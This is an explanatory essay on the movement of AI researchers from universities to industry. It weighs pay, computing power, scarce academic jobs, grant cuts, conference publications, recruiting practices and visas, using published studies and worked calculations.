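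This is weak evidence that offers don't change minds, because the survey asked about offers received since 2015, so everyone who reported one was still in academia afterwards, and many had presumably turned one down. Dreier and colleagues also didn't record what the offers paid, and only 3.6% of the sample, about 17 people, worked in mathematics or computer science. Responses to ordinary German job offers are a poor guide to how someone would respond to an offer of five times their salary.

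### Computing power and the other attractions

Computing power is an unusual job benefit because a researcher can't buy enough of it with a higher salary. If a professor's experiments need $2 million of computing a year, a $100,000 raise barely helps, so a university that matched an industry lab's salary might still lose this person. Twenty years ago, universities often had the advantage in resources. Agarwal and Ohyama calculate that in 2003 universities spent about $140,000 on research for each scientist doing basic research, while companies spent about $60,000.

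Even before the current boom, Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that PhD students who preferred industry cared more about salary, access to resources, and work close to practical use than those who preferred academia. Along with the salary, an AI lab can offer proprietary data, engineers to run large experiments, and products that put a new method in front of millions of users within months.

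The labs' unreleased models are a newer attraction. Chandar and Frazier write that lab employees use models months ahead of any available to the public. They cite OpenAI's estimate that, for its median researcher, AI agents do 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. For a researcher who wants to study the most capable systems, access to these models may matter as much as the chips.

Leaving a university can also free up time for research. The scientists in the German survey spent 52% of their working week on research, 22% on teaching, 18% on administration and 8% on passing knowledge to industry and others. Someone who dropped all the teaching and half the administration could do about 60% more research, though a company's own meetings and paperwork would take up some of that time. The survey has no separate figure for grant-writing, so it can't be used to tell how much the chance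 to escape it attracts researchers.

These attractions can't explain most moves by new graduates. Of the 2020 graduates whom Miserocchi and colleagues found in industry three years later, only about a fifth worked at the six large technology companies. Most of the others probably worked for companies with far less computing power than an AI lab. Better pay and available jobs more plausibly explain their moves. Trading firms also attract PhDs with very high pay, and few people go there to publish or to have a quick effect on the world.

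Pay isn't the only factor in how PhDs choose between employers within industry either. According to a 2023 summary by the business school ESMT Berlin of research by Roach and Sauermann, PhDs who join startups highly value autonomy and working with cutting-edge technology. Startups appealed to so many people that they could pick the most talented, and their employees came, on average, from higher-ranked PhD programmes than those at established firms.

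Computing power is a much more convincing motive for senior academics who join AI labs, but the best evidence for it is still what colleagues and journalists say. One possible check is to compare economists with computer scientists. AI companies recruited both in 2026, but most economists don't train large models. If economists leave at similar rates when they get similar offers, computing power can't be their main reason, though it could still be the main reason for someone who builds language models.

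### What the timing can show

The timing of the increases in researchers' moves roughly fits either pay or computing power as the cause. The highest industry salaries began to climb in the early 2010s. In 2011 Google set up a research team, Google Brain, that trained neural networks on about 16,000 processors. A year later the Toronto network won the image-recognition contest. The Becker Friedman Institute economists see a second turning point in 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer improved steadily with more data and computing power, which suited large companies.

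We can write the rise in the transition rate, Δm, as the sum of two effects, where Δp is the rise in relative pay and Δc is the rise in industry's advantage in computing power:

$$\Delta m = a\,\Delta p + b\,\Delta c$$

The transition rate rose by 1.2 percentage points between 2010 and 2021. Either pay or computing power could account for the whole increase, or each could account for half. A second turning point would help separate their effects only if pay and computing power had risen in different proportions the second time. If both doubled after 2012 and again after 2017, for example, the second period would add no information.

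After 2017, only moves to large, established firms became more common among young academics. The biggest firms had the most computing power and data, but they could also pay the most, so the choice of employer does not separate the effect of pay from the effect of those resources.

The two are also causally linked, because expensive experiments make good researchers worth more to a company. Holding one fixed while the other changes is therefore difficult even in principle, at least across the whole market.

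Neither explanation fits the earlier data very well. The transition rate rose by 57% between about 2001 and 2010, before the deep-learning boom and the sharp rise in top pay, and by slightly less, 55%, from 2010 to 2021. The 2010 starting point may exaggerate the later increase, because hiring had dropped sharply after the 2008 financial crisis. Something was already drawing AI researchers out of universities, and it may have continued to do so after 2012.

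### How to isolate the effect of pay

The most direct approach would be to repeat Stern's study with AI researchers, recording every offer each person received, including those they refused, along with the pay, the computing power per researcher and the rules on publishing. If people regularly chose the higher-paying of two labs with similar computing power, that would be good evidence that pay matters. But a lab that badly wants someone may offer both more money and more chips, which would make the effects of the two hard to separate.

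Another approach is to find changes in pay that are unrelated to computing power. If a country cut its tax on share awards, researchers there would take home more from the same job at the same lab. Economists could then check whether more academics left than in similar countries without a tax cut. A fall in one company's share price would be less useful, because it might also lead the company to hire fewer people or buy fewer chips.

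A lottery for computing time could measure how access to computing power, rather than pay, affects the decision to leave. If a government gave large amounts of computing time to randomly chosen academics, the winners and losers would face the same industry salaries, so any difference in departures beyond chance would be due to computing power. The lottery would need many participants. Suppose 500 academics aged 40 or over won and 500 lost. At the 2021 transition rate of 1.1% a year, about 16 losers would leave within three years. If computing time cut departures by a third, about 11 winners would leave, and a difference of five could easily be chance. Among academics under 40, who leave at 6.6% a year, about 93 losers and 62 winners would leave, a difference much harder to attribute to chance.

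The cheapest option is a survey in the style of Sauermann and Roach. Researchers would choose between two imaginary jobs at a time, with pay, computing power and freedom to publish varied at random. Their choices would show how much pay they would trade for more computing power or freedom to publish. Checking where they worked three years later, as Dreier and colleagues did in Germany, would show whether those willing to leave for the least pay were the ones who left.

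## Does a shortage of academic jobs push researchers into AI?

A shortage of academic jobs pushes some researchers into AI, but in computing it probably matters less than the pay and jobs that companies offer. Most computing PhDs could never become professors, because the average American professor trains about nine of them over a career but leaves only one vacancy at retirement. However, many graduates prefer a company job, and universities often fail to hire the candidates they choose. Permanent posts are much scarcer in fields such as chemistry, so researchers there have a stronger reason to leave academia, though evidence on how many end up in AI is limited.

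### How many PhDs does a professor train?

An American engineering professor trains an average of 7.8 PhDs over a career, according to *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Ghaffarzadegan, Xue and Larson, 2013). The paper treats this average as a basic reproductive number, $R_0$, which in epidemiology is the average number of people one infected person infects. If the number of professorships stays the same, only one of the professor's graduates can take over the post, so a graduate's chance of getting it is 1 in 7.8, or about 13%.

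Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021, assuming that a career lasts 20 years:

$$R_0 = \frac{\text{new PhDs in a year}}{\text{tenured and tenure-track professors}} \times 20$$

An engineering PhD's chance of becoming a professor fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014, then settled between 11% and 12%. For computer scientists, it was about 12% from 2018 to 2021.

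More recent data give a similar figure for computing. In 2025 the median department awarded about 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor, according to the Computing Research Association (CRA). At that rate, each professor would produce nine PhDs over 20 years, and each graduate would have about an 11% chance of a tenure-track job.

The result depends on how long careers last and whether departments are growing. A professor who works for 30 years trains 13 or 14 PhDs, which lowers the chance to about 7%. Growth raises it. In the 89 departments that CRA uses for its staffing trends, the number of tenure-track and tenured professors grew by about 2.3% a year between 2020 and 2025. With 20-year careers, retirements free 5% of posts a year, and growth adds another 2.3%:

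$$\frac{0.05 + 0.023}{0.45} \approx 16\%$$

Actual hiring fits this range. The departments in CRA's survey hired 303 assistant professors in 2025 and awarded 2,198 PhDs, or 14 hires for every 100 PhDs. About a third of those hires came from other universities, so newcomers got fewer than 14 jobs for every 100 PhDs.

A shortage of academic jobs can push researchers out every year, but it has changed too little to explain why more AI researchers now leave academia. A computer science PhD's chance of a professorship fell from about 14% in 2006–2009 to about 12% in 2018–2021, while the rate at which AI academics under 40 leave academia rose by half between 2010 and 2021.

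### The postdoc as a bet

A graduate who can't get a professorship straight away can take a postdoc and try again later. The postdoc is then a bet. It costs *C*, the pay given up while doing it, and with probability *p* it leads to a permanent job worth *B* more to this person than a career in industry:

$$\text{value of the bet} = pB - C$$

Suppose Ana has just finished a computing PhD and could start an ordinary industry job at $180,000. Two years as a postdoc would cost her about $227,000 in lost pay. She values a professor's freedom and security at $100,000 a year, but as an assistant professor she would earn about $20,000 a year less than in industry, even with summer pay. The professorship is therefore worth $80,000 a year more to her than the industry job, or $1.6 million over 20 years.

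| Chance of a professorship | Expected benefit | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $800,000 | $573,000 |
| 33% | $528,000 | $301,000 |
| 20% | $320,000 | $93,000 |
| 14% | $224,000 | About zero |
| 10% | $160,000 | –$67,000 |
| 5% | $80,000 | –$147,000 |

Ana should take the postdoc if her chance is above about 14%. If she discounts future money by 5% a year, the threshold rises to about 23%, because she pays the cost now and gets most of the benefit much later.

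Roy and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of postdocs in the physical sciences and engineering get a tenure-track job within five or six years of their PhD. That figure is a better guide to Ana's chances than the 11% for the average PhD, which includes people who never tried for a professorship. With about a one-in-three chance, the postdoc is a sensible choice for someone with Ana's tastes, but someone who values academic life at only $40,000 a year would be worse off on average for taking it.

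Now suppose a top AI lab offers Ana $425,000. A professorship would pay about $265,000 a year less, and she would give up at most $100,000 for one, so she should take the lab's offer even if a professorship were certain. The shortage of academic jobs therefore matters most to people choosing between a postdoc and an ordinary industry job, and hardly at all to most people with offers from the richest employers.

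### Empty posts and unsuccessful applicants

Computing departments tried to hire 388 assistant professors in 2025 and filled 78% of the posts, according to the Computing Research Association. They filled 26 of 46 associate professor posts (57%). Departments most often said that posts of any kind had stayed empty because candidates turned down their offers (46% of answers). They said in only 21% of answers that they couldn't find anyone who met their hiring goals.

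Departments can struggle to hire even while many applicants struggle to find a job. Suppose 10 departments have one post each and there are 60 applicants. If every department makes its offer to one of the same six people, at least four posts stay empty and at least 54 applicants get no offer. Departments could lower their standards, but a professor may stay for 30 years, so many would rather search again the next year.

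Rejected offers also don't show that companies are outbidding universities, because a candidate with four university offers has to reject three of them, and CRA doesn't report where people went instead.

The backgrounds of new assistant professors suggest that researchers have to wait for faculty jobs even in computing. Recent postdocs took 38% of the jobs, people from other universities 34% and new PhDs only 17%. Of those hired straight from a PhD or a postdoc, roughly 70% had done a postdoc.

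The shortage is much worse in chemistry. *Biased Beliefs and Entry into Scientific Careers* (Ganguli, Gaulé and Vuletić Čugalj, 2021) cites a list of 152 tenure-track openings at research-intensive American universities in 2016, when about 2,700 people finished chemistry PhDs. Almost all the American departments in CRA's survey are also at research-intensive universities, so the figures for the two fields are roughly comparable.

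| | Computing, 2025 | Chemistry, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| New PhDs | 2,198 | About 2,700 |
| Openings for new professors | 388 | 152 |
| Openings per 100 new PhDs | 18 | 6 |
| New PhDs who stay in academia (computing) or take a postdoc (chemistry) | About 700 | About 900 |
| Openings per 100 of these | 55 | 17 |

The bottom two rows are rough estimates. They apply computing's 32% academic share to all its graduates and assume that a third of chemists take a postdoc, as Ganguli and colleagues report. They also leave out foreign applicants and earlier graduates who are still looking, so the real odds are worse in both fields. But on either measure, computing has about three times as many openings per candidate as chemistry.

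High pay outside academia helps make academic jobs easier to get for computing PhDs who still want them. If every computing PhD who joined a company had applied for professorships instead, there would have been about three times as many applicants.

Chemists also need a postdoc to get a tenure-track job. Ganguli and colleagues describe moving directly from a PhD to such a job as "essentially unheard of". Many chemists therefore spend years in a temporary job before they learn whether they can stay in academia. But the chemical and pharmaceutical industries employ many people with chemistry PhDs, so a chemist who gives up on academia needn't retrain for AI.

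### The American funding shock

The prospects of many American researchers worsened suddenly in 2025. Within days of taking office in January, the new administration froze nearly all federal grants and loans, though it later withdrew the order. Federal agencies then cancelled research grants and capped the overheads universities could charge, according to Kritika Agarwal's *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*, written for the Association of American Universities. The Association of American Medical Colleges reported that more than a dozen universities announced hiring freezes that March. By July, *Survey of US postdocs finds threefold increase in job losses* (Udesky, 2025) had reported results from the National Postdoctoral Association.

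*Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 biomedical PhD students and postdocs in March 2025. It asked how likely they were to stay in academia, and how they would have answered six months earlier. The share who thought they were likely to stay fell from 66% to 44%, and the share who expected to remain in the United States fell from 93% to 72%.

People who are angry about the present may remember the past as better than it was. The economists could check for this bias in one question, about satisfaction with doing a PhD, because about a quarter of the respondents had already answered it before the end of 2024. Those earlier ratings showed no sign of the bias, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026), but the check didn't cover the question about staying in academia.

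The low response rate is a bigger problem. About 7% of the more than 13,000 people contacted replied, and they were quite possibly the most worried. If nobody else had changed their mind, the fall among everyone contacted would be about 1.5 percentage points instead of 22. That assumption is extreme, and a large fall is much more likely, but we can't tell from the survey how large it was.

Sadun also pointed out that people don't always do what they say they will, and the survey didn't ask where respondents would go. The Boston Globe's *‘My scientific career is essentially over.’* (2026) opens with three scientists affected by the upheaval. One was moving a cancer laboratory from Harvard to Texas, another had taken a research job with New York City, and a third was starting again in Canada. None of them joined an AI company. Three examples chosen by journalists are weak evidence, but they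 show that scientists leaving Massachusetts universities can go to a variety of places.

Some biomedical researchers could move into AI, particularly those who already write software or analyse large datasets. Most of the others would find it easier to move to a hospital, a drug company or a foreign university. So although the shock is strong evidence that young scientists are thinking of leaving academia, it is weak evidence that they are becoming AI engineers.

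The decline was milder in computing. In CRA's 89 departments, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% in 2025, associate professors by 1.1% and full professors by 5.4%. This was the first time since at least 2020 that all three ranks shrank in the same year. But the departments expected to have about 11% more assistant professors a year later, and some of the fall may reflect failed searches rather than a lack of openings.

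### Telling a push from a pull

A push, such as a university hiring freeze, sends more researchers to companies by making academia worse, while a pull, such as a pay rise in industry, does so by making industry better. The two have opposite effects on industry pay. When universities stop hiring, more PhDs apply to companies, which can then fill their jobs without paying more. Companies have to raise pay when they want more researchers than they can find.

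Long-run data suggest that researchers moved into AI mainly because industry demand grew. In the Becker Friedman Institute study, the number of AI researchers in industry grew more than sixfold between about 2001 and 2020, and their pay rose, especially at the top. If a shortage of academic jobs had caused most of the growth, pay should have stagnated or fallen. A shortage may still have contributed, in which case pay would have risen even faster without it.

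In 2024, industry's share of new computing PhDs briefly fell while academia's rose. If people joined companies mainly because they couldn't find academic jobs, this would mean that academic jobs had become easier to get. The number of assistant professors in CRA's departments peaked that year, which is some evidence that they had.

Weaker hiring by companies probably explains most of the dip. Between November 2022 and January 2023, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google announced tens of thousands of job cuts, which left new PhDs competing with experienced people who had lost their jobs. The dip came a year after the layoffs, probably in part because many 2023 graduates had accepted their offers before the cuts.

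The government's survey of new PhDs supports the same conclusion. As definite industry jobs fell in 2024, postdocs rose from about 21% of definite plans to about 26%. Some graduates who wanted company jobs and couldn't get them seem to have taken postdocs, where they could wait for hiring to recover. This is the reverse of the usual account, in which people settle for industry when academia has no room for them.

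Industry's share recovered in 2025, when the departments that CRA follows also produced more graduates. If graduates with unknown jobs went to the same places as the rest, and CRA's shares for all computing PhDs also apply to computer science, the two years compare roughly as follows:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science PhDs | 1,164 | 1,351 |
| To industry | About 640 | About 830 |
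| To academia | About 470 | About 450 |

Universities took about as many graduates as before, and companies took all of the increase. Graduates may have been pushed into industry because universities didn't expand to match the larger class, or pulled in because companies were investing heavily in AI and hiring again. If the median industry salary for 2025 graduates is well above the $180,000 of 2024, the pull was probably stronger. A flat or lower salary would suggest that graduates had fewer alternatives.

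### Soviet mathematicians and sudden grant cuts

A cleaner test needs an event that makes academic jobs scarcer without changing what companies pay. The collapse of the Soviet Union was close to such an event. After 1992 many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States, where they competed for jobs with Americans in the same specialities. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, by Borjas and Doran, follows the Americans through records of publications, citations and affiliations.

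Mathematicians whose research overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive. They were also more likely to move to lower-quality institutions and to stop publishing. The NBER, an American economics research organisation, attributes this to more mathematicians competing for a relatively fixed number of research jobs.

This is good evidence that scarcity can force people out of research jobs they would otherwise have kept, but it is less clear where they went. A mathematician who stopped publishing may have joined a bank or a software company, or stayed at a college and taught more. Many seem to have preferred a worse academic job to leaving academia. Today's AI researchers have much better-paid alternatives, so a similar shock might send more of them to companies.

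Cuts in research grants offer another test. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) linked grants at 22 American universities to Census Bureau data on researchers' careers. It compared researchers in narrow fields that had large, temporary cuts in federal funding with otherwise similar researchers in fields that did not. After a cut, researchers published less and were less likely to start high-tech companies, but they patented more.

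*The Color of Money*, an earlier version of the research by Babina, He and colleagues, found that researchers with a higher share of federal funding were more likely to stay in academia and less likely to join an established company. When the federal share fell, private funding partly replaced it and had the opposite effects.

The result could reflect a push, a pull or both. A researcher who loses a grant may leave because there is no money for next year's salary. But a researcher who replaces the grant with company money gets to know the company, which may then offer a job. Large technology companies already fund university research in AI, so the second route could matter a lot there.

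The 2025 cuts may have larger effects than the ones Babina and colleagues studied. A postdoc can look for work in a neighbouring field when funding falls in one narrow field, but few laboratories can take on extra people when it falls across most of science at once. Companies might not have enough jobs for all the displaced researchers either.

### Do PhD students still want to be professors?

The ratio of nine PhDs to each vacancy overstates the push if many of those PhDs don't want an academic job. *The declining interest in an academic career* (Roach and Sauermann, 2017) followed 854 science and engineering PhD students at 39 American universities. The students rated how attractive they found various careers, "putting job availability aside", in 2010, when they were in the first or second year of their PhD, and again three years later.

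At the start, 80% were attracted to an academic research career. Three years later 55% still were, and 25% had lost interest. Another 5% had gained interest and 15% had never had any.

Students who lost interest became only slightly more pessimistic about a PhD's chance of a faculty job than those who stayed interested. Their average estimate fell from 49% to 29%, compared with a fall from 49% to 34% among the others. The two groups also changed their views about the length of postdocs and the supply of research money by similar amounts. If scarcity had put students off, the differences should have been much larger.

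The kind of work they liked did change. Among those who lost interest in academia, the share with a strong interest in basic research fell from 87% to 53%, and the share who thought it important to choose their own projects fell from 86% to 61%. The share who thought pay was important barely changed in either group.

Roach and Sauermann conclude that many students turn away from academia for reasons other than the shortage of jobs. That seems right, but the study doesn't rule out some effect of scarcity. The margin of error is wide enough that a 20-point fall in a student's estimate of the odds could have raised the relative risk of losing interest by up to about a third. Students may also stop wanting a job because they don't expect to get it, so one who has given up on a professorship might sincerely report that basic research no longer appeals.

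In the sample, 15% of computer scientists lost interest in an academic career, the lowest share of any field. Near the end of their PhDs, 73% of them found an academic research career attractive, though only 87 of the 854 students were in computing. In recent years, only about a third of new computing PhDs have gone into academia. A shortage of academic jobs could explain part of that gap. But students rated each career separately, so some who found academia attractive may have preferred a company job. The survey also predates the boom in AI pay.

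Students can only respond to a shortage of academic jobs if they know about it, and many underestimate it. In 2017, Ganguli and colleagues surveyed 1,330 chemistry PhD students. On average, the students put their own chance of becoming a tenure-track professor at a research-intensive university at 24%, but only about 5% of graduates do. They overestimated their classmates' chances just as much, so overconfidence in their own ability does not fully explain the error. They were even more optimistic about publishing, expecting to produce a combined 310 first-author papers in *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell* before graduating, compared with the six or seven expected from past records.

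The economists then sent some of the students a link to a website showing what share of each department's past graduates had become professors. The share was below 10% in every department. A year later, these students had lowered their estimates of their own chances by 3.8 percentage points more than students who received no link. But they were no less likely to take a postdoc after graduating. The published version, *Chasing the academic dream* (2022), reports the same result. The information even made academic careers seem more attractive, perhaps because students value a job more when few people get it.

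The odds may still affect students' choices, because the information may have changed their beliefs too little to change their decisions. With Ana's numbers, a 24% chance makes the postdoc worth about $157,000. Lowering the chance by 3.8 points still leaves it worth about $96,000, so she would take it either way. She would turn it down only if she believed her chance was below 14%. Many students who received the link may also never have opened it, since the economists could confirm visits by only about 35%.

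Foreign graduates may also have reason to take a postdoc even when their odds of becoming a professor are poor. Ganguli and colleagues note that American universities don't face the same limits on H-1B visas as companies do, so a postdoc can be a way for these graduates to stay in the country. This could matter a great deal in computer science, where foreign students earned about half of the doctorates that CRA counted in 2025. An AI company that can secure a visa may be able to hire these graduates later.

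## Which academics do AI companies hire, and how do they find them?

Large technology companies mostly hire young academics who have published at AI conferences. Having a paper accepted seems to help in itself, since among authors with similar referee ratings, those whose papers were accepted were more likely to join a large technology firm over the next three years. Companies often meet these researchers at conferences and through internships, before they finish their PhDs.

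### Publications and the first job

Computer scientists publish mainly at annual conferences, which select papers much as journals do in other fields. Miserocchi and colleagues compared the first jobs of 148,080 people with the number of conference papers each had published before finishing their highest degree. They counted papers at 24 AI conferences separately from papers in other areas of computing, and adjusted for sex, race, graduation year and university. The last two columns of the table show the percentage-point change in a person's chance of each job per additional paper.

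| First job | Share of people | Per AI paper | Per other computing paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any industry job | 54.4% | +0.16 | –0.14 |
| One of six large technology firms | 7.7% | +0.53 | –0.10 |
| Research scientist | 7.7% | +0.79 | –0.29 |
| Engineer | 27.0% | –0.65 | +0.04 |
| Any academic job | 34.4% | –0.05 | +0.25 |
| Tenure track | 7.9% | –0.01 | +0.22 |

People with more AI papers are more likely to become research scientists, and people with more papers in other areas of computing are more likely to take academic jobs. The negative figure for engineers is close in size to the gain for research scientists, so people with AI papers may be getting research jobs instead of engineering ones. Publishing probably doesn't put employers off. The effects are small. People with three extra AI papers are 2.4 percentage points more likely to become research scientists.

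Revelio Labs' *AI prompts a rise in career changes* (2026) lists academia and research among the most common backgrounds of people who switch into AI engineering or AI project coordination. Academics seem to need something other than papers to be hired, such as the years of software development experience that Google asks of its research engineers.

Publishing still matters for hiring after an academic's first job. In any given year, about 0.6% of the academics in the sample moved to one of the six firms. For those who had just published an AI paper, the chance was 0.8 percentage points higher, or more than double.

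### An experiment with rejected papers

None of this shows that papers get people hired. Someone who has always wanted to work at Google might write AI papers for that reason, and might have got the job without them. Ideally, economists would choose at random which papers get published and see what happened to their authors. Miserocchi and colleagues found a setting closer to that experiment in the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that releases every submission, including rejected ones, with the referees' reports and the final decision.

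Three or four referees rate each ICLR paper from 1 to 10, where 6 means "marginally accept", and an editor then decides. Editors accepted more than 80% of papers with an average above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. Between those scores, the decision depends heavily on which editor and referees a paper gets, so two authors with equally good papers can get opposite decisions. The economists cite a 2014 test at NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, in which a second editor rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted.

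The economists looked at nearly 18,000 people submitting to ICLR for the first time, none of whom had worked at one of the six firms in the previous year. There were 5,826 accepted authors and 11,963 rejected ones. A direct comparison would be unfair because the accepted papers were much better, with an average rating of 6.5 against 4.4. To correct for this, the economists gave more weight to rejected authors who had come close. They estimated each author's probability of acceptance, *p*, from the ratings and the author's background, and counted each rejected author as

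$$\text{weight} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

people. Suppose 100 authors each have a 75% chance. About 75 get in and 25 don't, so each of the 25 has to stand in for three accepted authors, and 0.75 / 0.25 is indeed 3. A rejected author with a 20% chance counts as only a quarter of a person. The economists chose the probabilities so that the two groups matched exactly on most of the characteristics they could measure:

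| | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common referee rating | 6.31 | 4.00 | 6.31 |
| Lowest rating | 5.46 | 3.27 | 5.46 |
| Average rating | 6.54 | 4.43 | 6.16 |
| Age | 30.6 | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| Student or postdoc the year before | 49% | 45% | 49% |

After the conference, the share working at the six firms rose by about 3.5 percentage points among the reweighted rejected authors and 7.9 among the accepted ones, so acceptance added 4.4 points. The effect was about 3 points after one year and between 4.5 and 6.7 in the next two years.

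| Position the year before | Effect of acceptance (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.4 | ±2.8 |
| Students and postdocs | 5.7 | ±4.5 |
| Other academics | 1.7 | ±1.9 |
| Industry, outside the six firms | 4.2 | ±5.7 |

The effect was largest for students and postdocs, reaching 9.4 points in the third year, probably because companies have little else to judge them by, while one more paper barely changes a senior professor's long record. Some people are so well known that companies hardly need a signal. According to Tiku, the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics.

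### Can we believe the result?

The result is causal only if the accepted authors and the reweighted rejected authors had the same prospects apart from the decision. One reason for doubt is that the economists didn't match the groups on average rating, and the table of characteristics shows a remaining gap of 0.38 points. Editors also read the reports, not just the scores. In a separate check, the economists paired 1,263 accepted authors with similar rejected ones and used a language model to help predict acceptance from the text of the reports. The predicted chance of acceptance was about 65% for the accepted papers and 50% for the rejected ones. If the accepted papers were still a little better, part of the effect may be due to the quality of the work rather than the decision.

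Reweighting also raised the estimate from 2.4 points to 4.4, which is odd, because a fairer comparison should have shrunk it if accepted authors were just better researchers. The reweighted figure depends on a limited number of highly rated authors who were unlucky, and its margin of error is twice as wide. The main estimates use 50,994 yearly records, which is only about 5,700 people if each has all nine years of data. Still, the paired comparison gave similar results. Accepted authors were also no more likely than rejected ones to report having a full-time job, so the effect doesn't seem to come from successful people updating their online profiles.

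The evidence that acceptance helps is good, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain. A rejected author can submit the same paper elsewhere, so the experiment measures the value of getting into ICLR at the first attempt, which is probably less than the value of publishing at all. It also counts a move to OpenAI or Anthropic as a failure to join a top firm, because neither is one of the six. The job histories end in 2023, so the experiment can't show whether acceptance matters as much to the AI labs that now compete hardest for researchers.

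### Men and women

Acceptance seems to have affected men's and women's careers differently. Among male students and postdocs, it raised employment at the six firms by 9.4 percentage points after three years but did not raise their chances of a tenure-track job. Among women, it raised the chance of a tenure-track job by 4 percentage points in the year of the conference and 7 points over the next two years, with no lasting effect on employment at the six firms.

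The groups are small. The comparison without reweighting, which shows the same pattern, included only 218 accepted women, so a 7-point difference is about 15 people. I think that is too few to support a theory on their own, but other data support the same pattern.

Women's share of academic AI researchers in the United States rose from 16% in the early 2000s to 29% by 2020, according to the Becker Friedman Institute study, while their share in industry rose only from 19% to 23%. Among the top earners, women's share rose from 8% to 18% in academia and from 11% to 12% in industry. Among new computing PhDs, women are also less likely than men to take company jobs.

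Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities were trying harder to hire women. Women may also have preferred academic jobs, or received fewer offers from the six firms. The data include where people went but not which offers they had, so it isn't possible to tell these explanations apart.

### Young and highly cited

Other research also finds that companies recruit young researchers with strong records. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), by Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, used survival analysis, which estimates how likely someone still in academia is to leave at each point in time. It found that researchers with more influential work were more likely to leave, and that those working on deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, were much more likely to. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), also by Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, found that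 young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move.

In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026), Sanders and Schneier write that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This figure comes from a model and combines differences in career stage and citations, so it doesn't measure the effect of either one alone.

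A ratio that large is also possible only if veterans almost never leave. If 1% of them left each year, all the young stars would have to leave within a year. For the stars to leave at a believable 5% a year, the veterans' rate would have to be 0.05%, or one person in 2,000. In payroll records, the rate is 1.1% for academics aged 40 and over and 6.6% for those under 40, a ratio of six.

The gap probably exists because the 2025 paper relies on OpenAlex, a database of publications. A researcher who joins a company and never publishes again would probably not be counted as having moved, and this must be more common among people who had published little. The direction of the finding is believable, but the figure of 100 is best left out of any argument about how many people leave.

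The ages of people already in industry are consistent with this. In the Becker Friedman Institute data, the median age of AI researchers in industry fell from 39 to 37 over two decades, while in academia it stayed at about 42. Among the best-paid tenth in industry, it fell from 44 to 41. Academics under 30 who left mostly joined employers in information or in professional services, a category that includes much of the computer industry.

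### How companies meet researchers

Companies use conferences partly to recruit. They paid between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, which got them a booth and often a chance to host recruiting events. Google, Amazon and Facebook sponsored it every year from 2017 to 2025. New recruits at top labs often get around $425,000 a year, so a $100,000 sponsorship that led to even one extra hire there would cost less than three months of that person's pay.

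Miserocchi and colleagues tested whether sponsoring conferences helps companies hire researchers. Having a paper accepted raised a student's or postdoc's chance of joining one of that year's sponsors within three years by 10 percentage points, but nearly all of this came from the six large firms, which sponsor almost every conference and would want these people anyway. Smaller companies provide a better test because they sponsor in some years and not others. Acceptance raised the chance of joining one of these sponsors within a year by about 1 percentage point, and the economists found no increase for companies that had sponsored only the year before or after. Meeting recruiters in person therefore seems to help a little.

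Internships let companies and students learn much more about each other. Many computing PhD students spend a summer or two at a company, working on a research project with its staff. After three months, the company knows whether the student writes good code, takes criticism well and finishes things, none of which a referee's rating shows. The student learns what the job is like and gets used to the company's computing power. But a high rate of job offers to interns wouldn't prove that internships draw people out of academia, since students who already want a company job are more likely to apply for internships.

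Some companies get involved earlier by funding PhDs. In a fellowship, the company covers part of a student's costs and often offers a mentor or an internship. Under France's CIFRE scheme, the company employs the student for three years, a university laboratory supervises the thesis, and the state subsidises the company. The student graduates with three years' experience at a likely employer. A company could find this cheaper than bidding for the same person later, though a rival can still make a better offer when the student graduates.

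Companies also find researchers through professors. A supervisor knows which students are good long before their papers come out, and a company that hires the supervisor gains that knowledge. Sometimes it hires the students as well, as Google did with Hinton's. Companies can gain the same knowledge from professors who hold joint posts or take leave to work in industry. Fei-Fei Li, for example, took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google Cloud, and about one in nine academic AI researchers has a second job outside academia. A student whose supervisor spends half the week at a company can easily get an introduction there, while an equally good student without that connection may have to rely on getting a paper into ICLR.

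Companies also recruit former academics by hiring a startup's key staff without buying the startup. Sanders and Schneier call these deals "reverse-acquihires" and say technology firms spend billions on them.

### Birthplace and visas

A growing share of AI researchers in American industry is foreign-born. The share born in the United States fell from 51% in 2001–2010 to 45% in 2011–2021, while the share born in China rose from 15% to 19% and the share born in India from 8% to 10%, according to the Becker Friedman Institute study. The group as a whole grew from about 7,500 to 18,000, so the number born in the United States still roughly doubled, from 3,800 to 8,100, while the number born in China tripled.

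More recently, the United States has become less dominant as a destination. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that 40.6% of top AI researchers worked in China in 2025, up from 27.1% three years earlier, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. The figures come from Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. The two countries' combined share barely changed, from 73.5% to 74.8%. More Chinese researchers are choosing to work in China, which leaves fewer for American companies to hire even if universities everywhere train as many people as before.

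Foreign students earn about half of American computing doctorates, and visa rules affect which employers they can work for. Under long-standing rules, a student visa lets graduates in science and engineering work for up to three years after their degree. To stay longer, most need an H-1B visa. Companies compete for a fixed number of these each year, with a lottery if there are too many applications. Universities are exempt from this limit.

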